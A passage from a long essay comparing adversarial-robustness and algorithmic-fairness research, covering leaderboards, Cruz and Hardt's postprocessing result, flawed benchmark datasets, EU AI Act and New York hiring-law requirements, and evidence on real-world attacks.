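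Croce and colleagues accept that the threat model is narrow and call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient". A classifier that fails at 8/255 is also insecure against an attacker with no restrictions, who can make the same small changes. The narrow problem is also easier to study because the correct answer is nearly always known. In a footnote to the paper he wrote with Gilmer, Goodfellow argued that work on small changes can be useful basic research if it reveals something fundamental about deep networks.

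The argument from necessity is sound, but it does not show that solving the narrow problem helps solve the wider one. The evidence that it does is mixed. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy tended to do better on naturally damaged pictures and on similar pictures from other sources. These models often had higher ordinary accuracy as well, which could explain part of the improvement. Robust training made networks worse at recognizing that a picture belonged to none of their categories. Most of the robust networks were also badly underconfident. Confidence differed from accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for an ordinary network, though a simple correction removed much of the difference.

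Results against other attacks are more discouraging. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging option, accuracy fell below random guessing. How much this matters depends on how strong the strongest attacks were, but the result is no evidence that robustness within one limit protects a model in general. The 8/255 test is defensible as one of several that a secure classifier should pass, but it is much harder to defend as the main goal of a field that justified its work by pointing to real attackers.

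### How far does "incrementalism" fit?

Leaderboard-driven incrementalism is a pattern in which most papers seek small gains on a fixed score, whether or not these advance the original goal. Much of RobustBench's history fits this pattern. Its CIFAR-10 ranking has 54 entries dated from 2021 to 2024, and only four papers among them raised the record. Twenty-three of the entries score below the 59.53% that a team had reached in 2019. Many of those used smaller networks or no outside data, so not all were failed attempts at the record. But the central idea hardly changed after 2017, and the largest gains came from more data and bigger networks.

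The gains were still real within the threat model, and they did not come only from larger networks. A small network from 2021, PreActResNet-18, scores 58.50% after training on 100 million synthetic images, over 14 points more than Mądry and colleagues' much larger network. Researchers also learned how to divide computing power between network size and training data, which helped anyone who wanted a robust model that needed less computation.

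Evaluation also became more reliable. The four defended models with robust accuracy below 2% all date from 2019 or 2020, and two of them appeared at major conferences. Croce and Hein had found published scores more than 30 points too high. Among the 54 later entries, the largest known gap between AutoAttack's result and a stronger attack's is about 7 points. This comparison favors the later work, because the organizers exclude the kinds of defense that are hardest to test and nobody has designed an adaptive attack for most of the entries. Even so, leaderboard scores in 2024 were far more trustworthy than the scores in papers in 2018.

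Reliable scores also let researchers criticize the target. Bartoldson and colleagues could see from the scores that progress had slowed and ask why. They found the invalid pictures by studying a record-holding model's failures, and they called for new attacks that account for what people can still see in a picture. Two years later, researchers were still testing new defenses on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

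## Did fairness research fall into the same incrementalism?

Fairness researchers published hundreds of methods for making models fairer, but they never had a public ranking like RobustBench to show which ones worked best. Cruz and Hardt (2023) ran a large comparison in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* and found that a simple method from 2016 matched or beat every rival they tested.

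### Why fairness had no single leaderboard

A leaderboard ranks methods by a single number, and fairness researchers never agreed on which number to use. As the COMPAS dispute showed, some fairness criteria conflict, so people who care about different ones will rank the same models differently. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 papers on reducing bias. The 324 that reported experiments used 109 fairness metrics between them. The most popular, the difference in approval rates between groups, appeared in only 136, and 45% of the papers used a single metric.

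Even when researchers agree on a fairness criterion, they get a curve rather than a single score, because most methods let the user trade accuracy for equality. Suppose one model is 80% accurate with a 10-point gap between groups, and another is 78% accurate with a 4-point gap. Neither is better on both measures. The Pareto frontier is the set of results that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other.

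Ranking models by the size of the gap alone would not work either, because a bank that rejects every applicant has no gap. Robustness benchmarks do give useless classifiers low scores. One that labeled every CIFAR-10 picture "cat" would have a robust accuracy of 10%.

Fairness researchers also had less need for a standard test like AutoAttack, because they can calculate a gap between groups without searching for a worst case.

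### Three datasets and two toolkits

Fairness researchers did share a handful of datasets. The last column of the table gives the proportion of papers in Hort and colleagues' set of 324 that used each one.

| Dataset | People | Task | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 respondents to a 1994 US census survey | Predict whether income is above $50,000 | 77% |
| COMPAS | Defendants in Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014 | Predict rearrest within two years | 51% |
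| German Credit | 1,000 borrowers at a bank in southern Germany, 1973–1975 | Predict whether they paid every installment on time | 30% |

The average paper used 2.7 datasets. Researchers had others to choose from, but 48 of the 81 datasets in the survey appeared in only one paper each.

Fabris and colleagues suggest that these three datasets became standard because they featured in the field's founding papers and in ProPublica's investigation. After that, anyone with a new method had a reason to use them, since earlier results were available for comparison. The datasets also record sex, race or age, which many others do not, and the outcomes differ between groups.

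Two free software toolkits, IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) and Microsoft's Fairlearn, made such experiments easier. In March 2023, AIF360 included 13 methods for reducing bias and Fairlearn four. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) notes that both toolkits offered the Adult dataset as one of a few standard examples.

The toolkits could have made comparisons between methods routine, but Hort and colleagues found that many researchers skipped them. Of the papers that proposed changing the training data, 44% did not compare the new method with any other bias-reduction method. The figure was 36% for papers that changed the training process and 31% for those that adjusted a trained model. Most papers did compare their method with an ordinary model, which can show that a method reduces bias but not that it improves on earlier methods.

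### Equalized odds and postprocessing

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the method that later did so well. They wanted to achieve equalized odds, which requires that, for any two groups *a* and *b*,

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*, *Y* = *y*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *b*, *Y* = *y*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

For a bank, *Y* is 1 if an applicant would repay a loan, *Ŷ* is 1 if the bank approves it, and *A* is the applicant's group. With *y* = 1, the equation requires equal true positive rates (approval rates among people who would repay) across groups. With *y* = 0, it requires equal false positive rates (approval rates among people who would default). Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates.

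Postprocessing leaves the trained model alone and changes only how the bank uses its scores:

1. For each group, the bank calculates the true and false positive rates that every possible threshold would produce.
2. It finds the pairs of rates that it can achieve in every group.
3. From these, it chooses the pair that makes its errors least costly.

The second step may require a lottery. If no single threshold in a group produces the right pair of rates, the bank can use two. It might approve everyone who scores above 700, reject everyone below 640, and draw lots for those in between. Equal opportunity never requires a lottery if the scores vary smoothly.

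Every group must have the same pair of rates, so the group whose repayments the model predicts worst limits accuracy for everyone. Hardt and colleagues considered this an advantage because it gives the bank a reason to collect better information about that group. But until the bank does so, it also has to make worse decisions about the other groups.

They also proved that little is lost by leaving fairness until after training, provided that the scores are good:

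expected loss ≤ lowest possible loss under equalized odds + 2√2 · *d*.

Here *d* is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the share of people the model scores above it and the share the best possible scores would put above it, among people with the same group and outcome. If *d* is 0.01 and each wrong decision has a loss of 1, postprocessing adds at most about three errors per 100 decisions.

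Even so, many researchers assumed such a simple method must be inferior. Hort and colleagues found 212 papers that changed the training process, 123 that changed the data, and only 56 that adjusted a finished model.

### A test of seven years of improvements

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unreliable, partly because researchers usually applied postprocessing so strictly that the groups' error rates became exactly equal, while their own new methods left a small gap. Exact equality reduces accuracy, so the new methods had an unfair advantage. The popular toolkits had no version of postprocessing that allowed a gap.

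An invented example shows how much this can matter. A bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in each group would repay. Its model gives a high score to 45 of the 50 who would repay in group A but only 30 of the 50 in group B, and a low score to everyone else. If the bank approves all the high scorers, it makes 175 correct decisions out of 200, but the true positive rates are 90% and 60%, a gap of 30 points. A research team then proposes a method that reduces the gap to 10 points.

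| Method | Correct decisions out of 200 | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 175 | 30 points |
| Postprocessing to exact equality | 160 | 0 points |
| New method | 164 | 10 points |
| Postprocessing to a 10-point gap | 165 | 10 points |

The new method's advantage in accuracy comes entirely from its more lenient target, which allows a 10-point gap. To reach exact equality, the bank approves only 30 of the 45 high scorers in group A, chosen by lottery, and makes 160 correct decisions, compared with 164 for the new method. If the bank may also leave a 10-point gap, it can approve 35 of the high scorers and make 165 correct decisions.

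The other error was to compare methods built on different underlying models. A team that starts with a better model may get better results even if its fairness method adds nothing. Cruz and Hardt corrected for this with a step they call unprocessing. They took each finished model, including those trained to be fair, and measured how good its underlying scores were by choosing the thresholds that made it as accurate as possible, with no limit on the gap. They then postprocessed the most accurate model to every size of gap, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with all the original models.

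They used four standard types of model: gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They trained each type on its own and with each of five fairness methods, wherever the software allowed, which gave 20 combinations. They trained 50 versions of each combination, with different settings, in each of 11 scenarios, for a total of 11,000 models. Ten scenarios came from five census prediction tasks, each run once with four racial groups and once with only the two largest. The other came from a survey of medical spending. The datasets ranged from 49,000 to 2.3 million records.

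In every scenario, postprocessing the most accurate model matched or beat all other methods at every gap size, within the margin of error. The best rival methods changed the training process, and one of them took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

The rival methods were sometimes useful. In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing was one trained with a fairness method. That model had learned better scores, perhaps because the method used more computation. The bank in the example might therefore benefit from such a method, but it should then set the thresholds by postprocessing.

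Hardt helped invent postprocessing, so he had a stake in the result, but Cruz helped invent FairGBM, one of the methods that failed to beat it. Cruz and Hardt also released their code and detailed results, and the 2016 theorem had predicted that postprocessing would do well when the scores were accurate.

The result covers five fairness methods, a small part of the literature, because few of the others had software that was ready to use. It applies only to tabular data and to equalized odds. Other researchers have constructed artificial cases in which postprocessing does badly, though nothing like them appeared in the real data. Postprocessing also requires the bank to know each applicant's group and to treat applicants with the same score differently, which some institutions are unable or not allowed to do.

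### Flaws in the shared datasets

Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS and German Credit because both datasets have serious flaws. German Credit cannot be used to compare men and women, because it uses the same code for single men as for women who are married, separated or divorced. The original documentation described this code incorrectly, and *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) found that 10 of 22 papers using the dataset claimed to have extracted each person's sex from it. Another documentation error made it appear that fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German.

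A less obvious problem with Adult is its high income threshold of $50,000. Ding and colleagues traced the dataset's records to the original census survey and recovered people's exact incomes. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and about 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned less than $50,000. A model can therefore do well on these groups by predicting a low income for nearly everyone in them. A standard model was 85% accurate overall, but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women, even though models often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

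Ding and colleagues found that equalizing approval rates or true positive rates reduced accuracy much more when the income threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. Researchers who tested their fairness methods only on Adult would have underestimated this loss of accuracy.

Ding and colleagues released folktables to replace Adult. The software package provides newer census data for every US state, and researchers including Cruz and Hardt quickly adopted it. But its main income task keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can substitute for Adult, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) uses that version. Ding and colleagues also found that the effects of fairness methods varied widely between states, so a good result on one state's data may not hold elsewhere.

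Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *It's COMPASlicated* that the COMPAS dataset records who was rearrested, not who committed another crime. If the police patrol one neighborhood more heavily, its residents will appear more likely to reoffend. An algorithm with equal error rates across groups on these records could have very unequal error rates when measured against actual reoffending. The records of earlier arrests that a model uses to make predictions have the same problem.

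Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had also made a mistake in preparing the data. It had applied a two-year cutoff only to people who did not reoffend, so someone whose records covered just one year after the COMPAS assessment was included only if the police had rearrested them. This made the rate of reoffending look too high.

Bao and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using COMPAS as a general benchmark, but a widely used dataset is hard to abandon. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges their criticisms but still reports results on COMPAS, because its method builds on an earlier one that others had tested on the same data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses COMPAS as its real-world case study.

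Measurements on COMPAS can also depend heavily on chance. Most researchers train a few models and compare them. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models had very different error rates for each group, but combining many models reduced the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8 and 3 percentage points. Some of the unfairness that researchers claimed to remove may have come from the particular models they trained.

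Two papers can use the same dataset but prepare the data differently. Simson and colleagues examined 280 experiments in 142 papers, and half of the experiments that made predictions did not state clearly which information the model had used. Of the 59 papers that explained how they handled race in COMPAS, only one kept all six racial categories. Fifty-three reduced them to two, most by dropping everyone who was not Black or white.

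To see whether such choices matter, Simson and colleagues used a dataset about a Portuguese bank's phone sales. Nine papers had prepared it in seven different ways, for example by dividing customers into young and old at different ages. The researchers trained 13 models on each version and ranked them separately by predictive performance and by fairness, measured by how nearly they satisfied equalized odds. The average rank correlation between versions was 0.747 for performance but only 0.04 for fairness, where 1 means the rankings were the same and 0 means they were unrelated. In one case, the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on another.

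Fairness researchers also claimed small gains, but they lacked the fixed score used in robustness research. Their results could not be safely compared, so it was hard to tell whether the field was making progress. A leaderboard with one prepared dataset and an agreed gap between groups might have shown years earlier how well postprocessing works. But it would probably have used the Adult dataset, so researchers would have competed to equalize predictions of who earned more than $50,000 in 1994, a task with little practical value.

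### What a metric leaves out

A better dataset would not satisfy critics who think that researchers are measuring the wrong thing. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness is a property of a whole institution, such as a court, and not of the software it uses. The group included computer scientists who had worked on fairness themselves. They describe five traps:

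- **Framing:** researchers model the software but not the people who act on its output.
- **Portability:** they move a method from one setting to another, such as from lending to bail, where it may mislead or do harm.
- **Formalism:** they treat a mathematical definition as if it captured everything that people mean by fairness.
- **Ripple effects:** they overlook how a new tool changes the behavior and values of the people around it.
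- **Solutionism:** they never ask whether the best answer might involve no technology.

Judges' use of risk scores illustrates the first trap. Suppose a program recommends releasing 60 of 100 defendants in each of two groups, which satisfies demographic parity. If the judge overrules five of those recommendations in one group and 15 in the other, the release rates become 55% and 45%, a gap that a researcher who examined only the program would miss. Bao and colleagues cite studies suggesting that judges may depart from the recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

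A formula may not be enough, because the legality of a decision can depend on how the employer reached it. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for poor work may be legal, even though the outcome is the same.

Hardt and colleagues had already proved that their own criterion has a similar limitation. They described one score that uses a person's group directly and another that uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and determines who repays. Many people would object to the first score but not the second. Yet the groups, scores and outcomes can have the same statistics in both cases, so no test that uses only those three can tell the two scores apart.

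Selbst and colleagues recommend studying an institution before deciding whether to build anything for it. They do not want researchers to abandon mathematics, but they recommend that any model include at least one social element, such as the judge's likely response.

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) replied with a defence of technical research. Their co-authors included Kleinberg and Raghavan, who had helped to prove the impossibility result. They agreed that software cannot cure injustice, but argued that technical work can still support wider reform. It can measure a problem, as *Gender Shades* did for facial analysis. Microsoft and IBM then reported that they had improved their programs. Technical work can also show the limits of what technology can achieve and draw public attention to an old injustice.

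It can also force institutions to define their terms. A court may claim to assess the "risk" that a defendant will flee, but a program needs a precise outcome to predict. Many programs predict whether the defendant will miss a court date, which people often do because they lack transportation or have the wrong time. Once the definition is in writing, defendants and their lawyers can challenge it.

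This is a good defense of measuring unfairness, but it offers less support for the hundreds of papers on removing it. Abebe and colleagues warn that a measure can lose its value once people start aiming for it. US regulators, for example, treat it as evidence of discrimination if an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of another. The rule began as a way to spot possible discrimination, but some employers now concentrate on meeting it and neglect other kinds of bias. A researcher who tunes a model until its gap disappears on Adult uses a metric in much the same way.

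### Bias benchmarks for language models

Programs that work with text need different tests. Fabris and colleagues' survey already includes bias benchmarks for translation, sentiment analysis and language models. One of them, WinoBias, tests whether a program associates jobs with genders. In the sentence "The mechanic phoned the receptionist because she had finished the repair", "she" must refer to the mechanic. If a program makes more mistakes on sentences like this than on ones that fit the stereotype, it is probably relying on the stereotype.

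BBQ, which researchers at New York University released in 2021, tests models with questions about short stories. In one story, a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old might both apply for a programming job, and the question might be which of them is bad with computers. The correct answer is that the story does not give enough information to tell. Another version adds facts that determine the answer, sometimes against the stereotype, so a model cannot get a perfect score by always declining to answer.

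Tests like these can cover people the older datasets leave out, because researchers write the questions themselves. None of the 36 datasets that Simson and colleagues examined recorded religion, and the papers never used the few records of disability. BBQ includes questions about both religion and disability.

Such tests also produce scores that are easy to compare, so they suit a leaderboard better than Adult or COMPAS. Anthropic was still reporting BBQ results for its new models in 2025. But a model that answers every BBQ question correctly might still rank job applicants differently when only their names change, so companies that use it for hiring would need to test for that directly.

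Cruz and Hardt's simple remedy will often be unavailable for language models. To set thresholds, a bank needs a score for each applicant and a record of who repaid. A chatbot giving career advice doesn't produce such a score, and usually nobody records what happened to the person who asked.

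## Did either field change standards, law or deployed systems?

Robustness researchers justified their work by pointing to attackers, and fairness researchers by pointing to courts, banks and employers. Lawmakers and standards bodies have since adopted much of both fields' vocabulary but few of the scores researchers competed on, and companies can still ignore most of the resulting documents.

### Standards on robustness

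NIST, the US standards agency, revised AI 100-2, its guide to attacks on machine learning, in March 2025. The guide, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Biggio and Roli had built their threat models from the same three attacker characteristics.

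The guide follows the research closely. It describes how Carlini, Wagner, Athalye, Tramèr and others broke dozens of defenses, and it recommends testing new ones with strong adaptive attacks. It lists three kinds of defense that have held up:

- **Adversarial training.**
- **Randomized smoothing**, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. This allows a mathematical guarantee for changes up to a certain size.
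- **Formal verification**, which uses logical or mathematical tools to prove that no allowed change alters the network's answer.

All three reduce accuracy or require more computation, and Vassilev and colleagues say that designing a model that resists attack and stays accurate is an open problem. The guide is voluntary and explicitly makes no recommendation about how much risk an organization should accept, so it sets no score for companies to reach.

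The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks, numbered 24029. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report on existing methods. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full standard on choosing and applying formal methods. One of its criteria is stability, meaning that the network's output stays the same across a range of inputs. Researchers prove much the same property when they establish a lower limit on robust accuracy. According to the ISO/IEC listing, Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in June 2026, although voting had closed on April 28.

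### Adversarial examples in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will bind companies. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or act as safety components in medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Where appropriate, their providers must also take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, and "adversarial examples or model evasion".

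These terms come from the research literature, but the article does not specify a perturbation limit such as 8/255, an attack that systems must be tested against, or a minimum score. It leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission must encourage others to develop.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compared the article with the research and found that the same words have different meanings in each. In the Act, "robustness" covers accidents and errors, such as a hospital's new X-ray machine producing images unlike those in the training data. The Act places what researchers call adversarial robustness under "cybersecurity". The Commission introduced this division in its first draft of the Act in 2021, after earlier EU documents had treated resilience to attack as part of robustness.

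The division matters because a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, while its protection against attacks need only suit the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that lawmakers were more lenient about attacks because a provider has less control over them. A company could therefore comply even though nobody knows how to stop every adversarial example.

Researchers mostly test models, but the Act regulates whole systems, including sensors, databases and the software around the model. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component and then combine the results. A high ranking on RobustBench would be evidence about only one component, the model.

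Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often judge robustness by the drop in accuracy between ordinary and altered inputs. By that measure alone, a classifier that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust. They want technical standards and official guidelines to settle questions such as which measure to use.

The Commission requested those standards by April 30, 2025, but they are late. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cited the delay as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so no company has yet had to satisfy Article 15.

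### Bias standards and the AI Act

The Act's main provisions on bias will apply from the same dates. The European Commission's *Article 10* page shows them as amended in July 2026. Providers must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people the system will be used on.

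Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not specify a fairness criterion, so a bank could compare either approval rates or error rates across groups. But the article requires providers to consider what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". The makers of a risk score like COMPAS would have to address the fact that their records show arrests rather than crimes.

The 2026 amendments also made bias easier to measure. A company cannot compare error rates across racial groups without knowing people's race, and European data protection law restricts the use of that information. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendments extend this permission, under the same safeguards, to organizations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems.

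ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report from 2021, describes equalized odds, equal opportunity and demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro had introduced the first two at NIPS five years earlier. As a technical report, the document imposes no requirements.

NIST's Special Publication 1270 (March 2022) is closer to the views of Selbst and colleagues. It divides bias into systemic, human, and statistical or computational kinds, and warns that correcting the statistics alone will not be enough. IEEE 7003, a process standard that the engineering association IEEE published in January 2025, requires organizations that adopt it to identify the people a system affects and keep a "bias profile", a running record of their decisions about bias. They can choose their own fairness measures.

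### A hiring law with a formula

New York City's Local Law 144 does specify a measure. The city has enforced the law since July 2023 for employers that use software to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and, at least ten business days before using the tool, notify candidates who live in the city.

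The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs at a company, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women could do the work well. The company is choosing between two screening tools.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
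|---|---|---|
| Qualified men selected | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Unqualified men selected | 4 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Qualified women selected | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified women selected | 7 of 70 | 28 of 70 |
| Selection rates, men and women | 52% and 31% | 52% and 52% |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| True positive rates, men and women | 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% |
| False positive rates, men and women | 10% and 10% | 10% and 40% |

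The impact ratio compares selection rates, so it is a version of demographic parity. Tool A satisfies equalized odds exactly, but its impact ratio for women is 0.60. Tool B has an impact ratio of 1.0 but violates equalized odds, because it selects unqualified women four times as often as unqualified men.

The city had a practical reason to use it, since an auditor needs to know only who applied, which groups they belonged to and whom the tool selected. Checking equalized odds would also require knowing which rejected applicants would have done the job well, and employers seldom find that out.

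For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median. This can miss the disparity that matters most. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, two groups could have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top 5%.

Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio, so it would allow an employer to publish Tool A's result of 0.60 and keep using the tool.

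For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers that posted neither weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use the software it covers, and an employer can decide that its software doesn't "substantially assist" decisions and is therefore exempt. An outsider can't tell these employers from ones that are breaking the law.

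The city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. In December 2025, state auditors reported finding at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### Research, journalism and civil rights law

Machine learning conferences contributed little to the impact ratio, which researchers borrowed from US law. In 1971, the Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that a hiring test could be illegal if it disproportionately excluded Black applicants and had no proven connection to the job, even if the employer had not meant to discriminate. Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, more than 30 years before algorithmic fairness became a field. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 papers on fairness in software and found 13 that used the ratio, under its legal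 name of "disparate impact".

Federal support for this approach weakened in April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. New York's law does not depend on federal enforcement.

Journalism, research and litigation combined to change Facebook's system for housing ads. In October 2016, ProPublica reported that advertisers could exclude people from housing ads by race. In April 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues posted *Discrimination through Optimization*, for which they bought ads themselves and found that Facebook's software delivered some housing and job ads to audiences skewed by race or sex even when the advertiser had targeted everyone. The US housing department had charged Facebook with discrimination a few days earlier, but the study provided experimental evidence of the problem.

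In a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta, formerly Facebook, agreed to build a system so that the mix of sexes and estimated races among people who saw a housing ad would more closely match that of the whole eligible audience. The target resembles demographic parity, and Meta needed technical expertise to meet it. But the settlement was based on the Fair Housing Act of 1968, and better fairness algorithms alone would probably not have persuaded the company to act. *Gender Shades* is a clearer case of research changing products directly, since Microsoft and IBM reported improving the programs it had tested.

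The influence of robustness research is easier to trace. No comparable scandal or line of court cases preceded Article 15, and the attacks it lists closely match those in the research literature. But European officials were also pursuing a wider cybersecurity program, so the research's influence on the content of the duty is clearer than its influence on the decision to create one.

### Do real attackers use adversarial examples?

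Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues presented *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* at the first SaTML conference in 2023. They examined a commercial detector that uses images of web pages to identify phishing sites. The detector had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Apruzzese's team found that 100 of these were adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimization.

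This supports Gilmer and colleagues' suspicion that real attackers prefer simple methods. But the sample included only cases where the detector was uncertain, so it would have excluded any attack good enough to make the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless.

Other known attacks were simple too. In the second half of 2020, the identity verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, which US states used to verify people claiming unemployment benefits. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. Prosecutors later accused a New Jersey man of using wigs to get fake driver's licenses past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

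Security researchers have shown that more technical attacks are possible. The email security company Proofpoint attached its spam model's scores to the emails it scanned. Researchers sent many emails, collected the scores, trained a substitute model and used it to find messages that would evade the real one. Szegedy and colleagues had described the transfer effect behind this attack in 2013.

In 2022, security experts, AI researchers and officials met at a workshop organized by Georgetown and Stanford universities. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the workshop's report, says that attacks had so far happened mostly in research settings, although participants expected more as companies adopted AI. Participants wanted governments to go beyond writing standards, by providing places to test AI systems or enabling audits of their security,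 but did not call for sweeping new laws.

For a 2020 Microsoft study, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organizations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites this and later surveys as evidence that many practitioners are unaware of attacks on these systems or unconcerned about them.

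Eykholt and colleagues partly blame researchers. Because so many defenses have been broken, reviewers expect a new one to be nearly perfect, but they let attack papers assume access that a real attacker would rarely have. One paper from a 2023 security conference described how hospital staff could keep a detector from noticing their improper access to patient records. It assumed that the attacker knew the detector's inner workings and much of the hospital's access log. A week's log contained about 82,500 requests, of which Eykholt and colleagues estimate a doctor would see about 140.

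They also argue that researchers neglect protections outside the model. To find an adversarial example, an attacker usually sends a series of nearly identical inputs, which a service could notice. In one experiment, they attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network 100 times with projected gradient descent. Every attack succeeded after an average of about 21 queries. When they added a monitor that stored the last 50 queries and checked for similar ones, only seven attacks succeeded before it raised an alarm.

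An attacker who suspects such a monitor can send harmless pictures between attempts. The attack succeeded almost every time with more than 35 rounds of these pictures. Eykholt and colleagues reply that sending them takes time and money, and that an attacker who misjudges the monitor's memory could still trigger an alarm.

Monitoring cannot help if the attacker has a copy of the model and can prepare the picture privately. For example, the facial recognition company Clearview AI once left its source code and security credentials on a badly configured server, where an attacker could have used them to download model information. A robust network would still offer some protection in such a case. Eykholt and colleagues argue persuasively that monitoring deserves more research, but their argument is weaker if they mean that reviewers should relax their standards for claims about the model itself.

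### Fairness methods inside companies

The toolkits from IBM and Microsoft made fairness methods easier to try, but their existence does not show that companies use them to make decisions.

Nepomuceno and Petrillo used the European Commission's nine-level technology readiness scale to rate how close the work in the 95 papers they reviewed was to practical use. Only 11 papers reached the top two levels, at which a technology is complete or proven in operation. Fifty were at levels three to five, which range from proof of concept to early validation. Eighty-two papers came entirely from universities or research centers, and the other 13 were collaborations with companies. The review covers software engineering research and excludes unpublished company work, so it probably understates what companies do internally.

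Companies may also need different help from the kind researchers offer. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267. Most of the interviewees' teams considered data collection the most important place to intervene, whereas researchers had concentrated on algorithms. The Adult dataset still appeared in 48 of the 95 papers Nepomuceno and Petrillo examined.

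### Ethics rules at the conferences

In 2020, NeurIPS changed its rules to require that papers include a statement of their broader impact, including possible harm, and set up an ethics review for papers that raised concerns. Ethics reviewers advise the program chairs, who make the final decision.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analyzed 300 of the first statements. The statements covered subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied in how specific and certain they were. The study could not show whether writing a statement had changed anyone's research.

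In 2021, NeurIPS stopped requiring the separate statement and introduced a checklist with questions about limitations, societal impact, data, code and computing resources. Authors may answer "no" to a question if they explain why.

The best evidence that a checklist can change behavior comes from an earlier one on reproducibility, which NeurIPS introduced in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2020) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to nearly 75% in 2019. NeurIPS also began encouraging authors to submit code that year, so the checklist may not explain the whole increase.

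Checking whether authors have released their code is much easier than judging whether they have thought seriously about harm. ICML has required an impact statement since 2024, but authors who believe their paper has no consequences that need special mention can meet the requirement by copying a standard sentence that ICML provides.

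## How far has alignment gone down the same road?

Alignment papers now appear at all three conferences, and researchers have many shared benchmarks. They have not yet agreed on what a good score proves, and several recent studies give reasons to distrust popular benchmarks.

### Papers and subject areas

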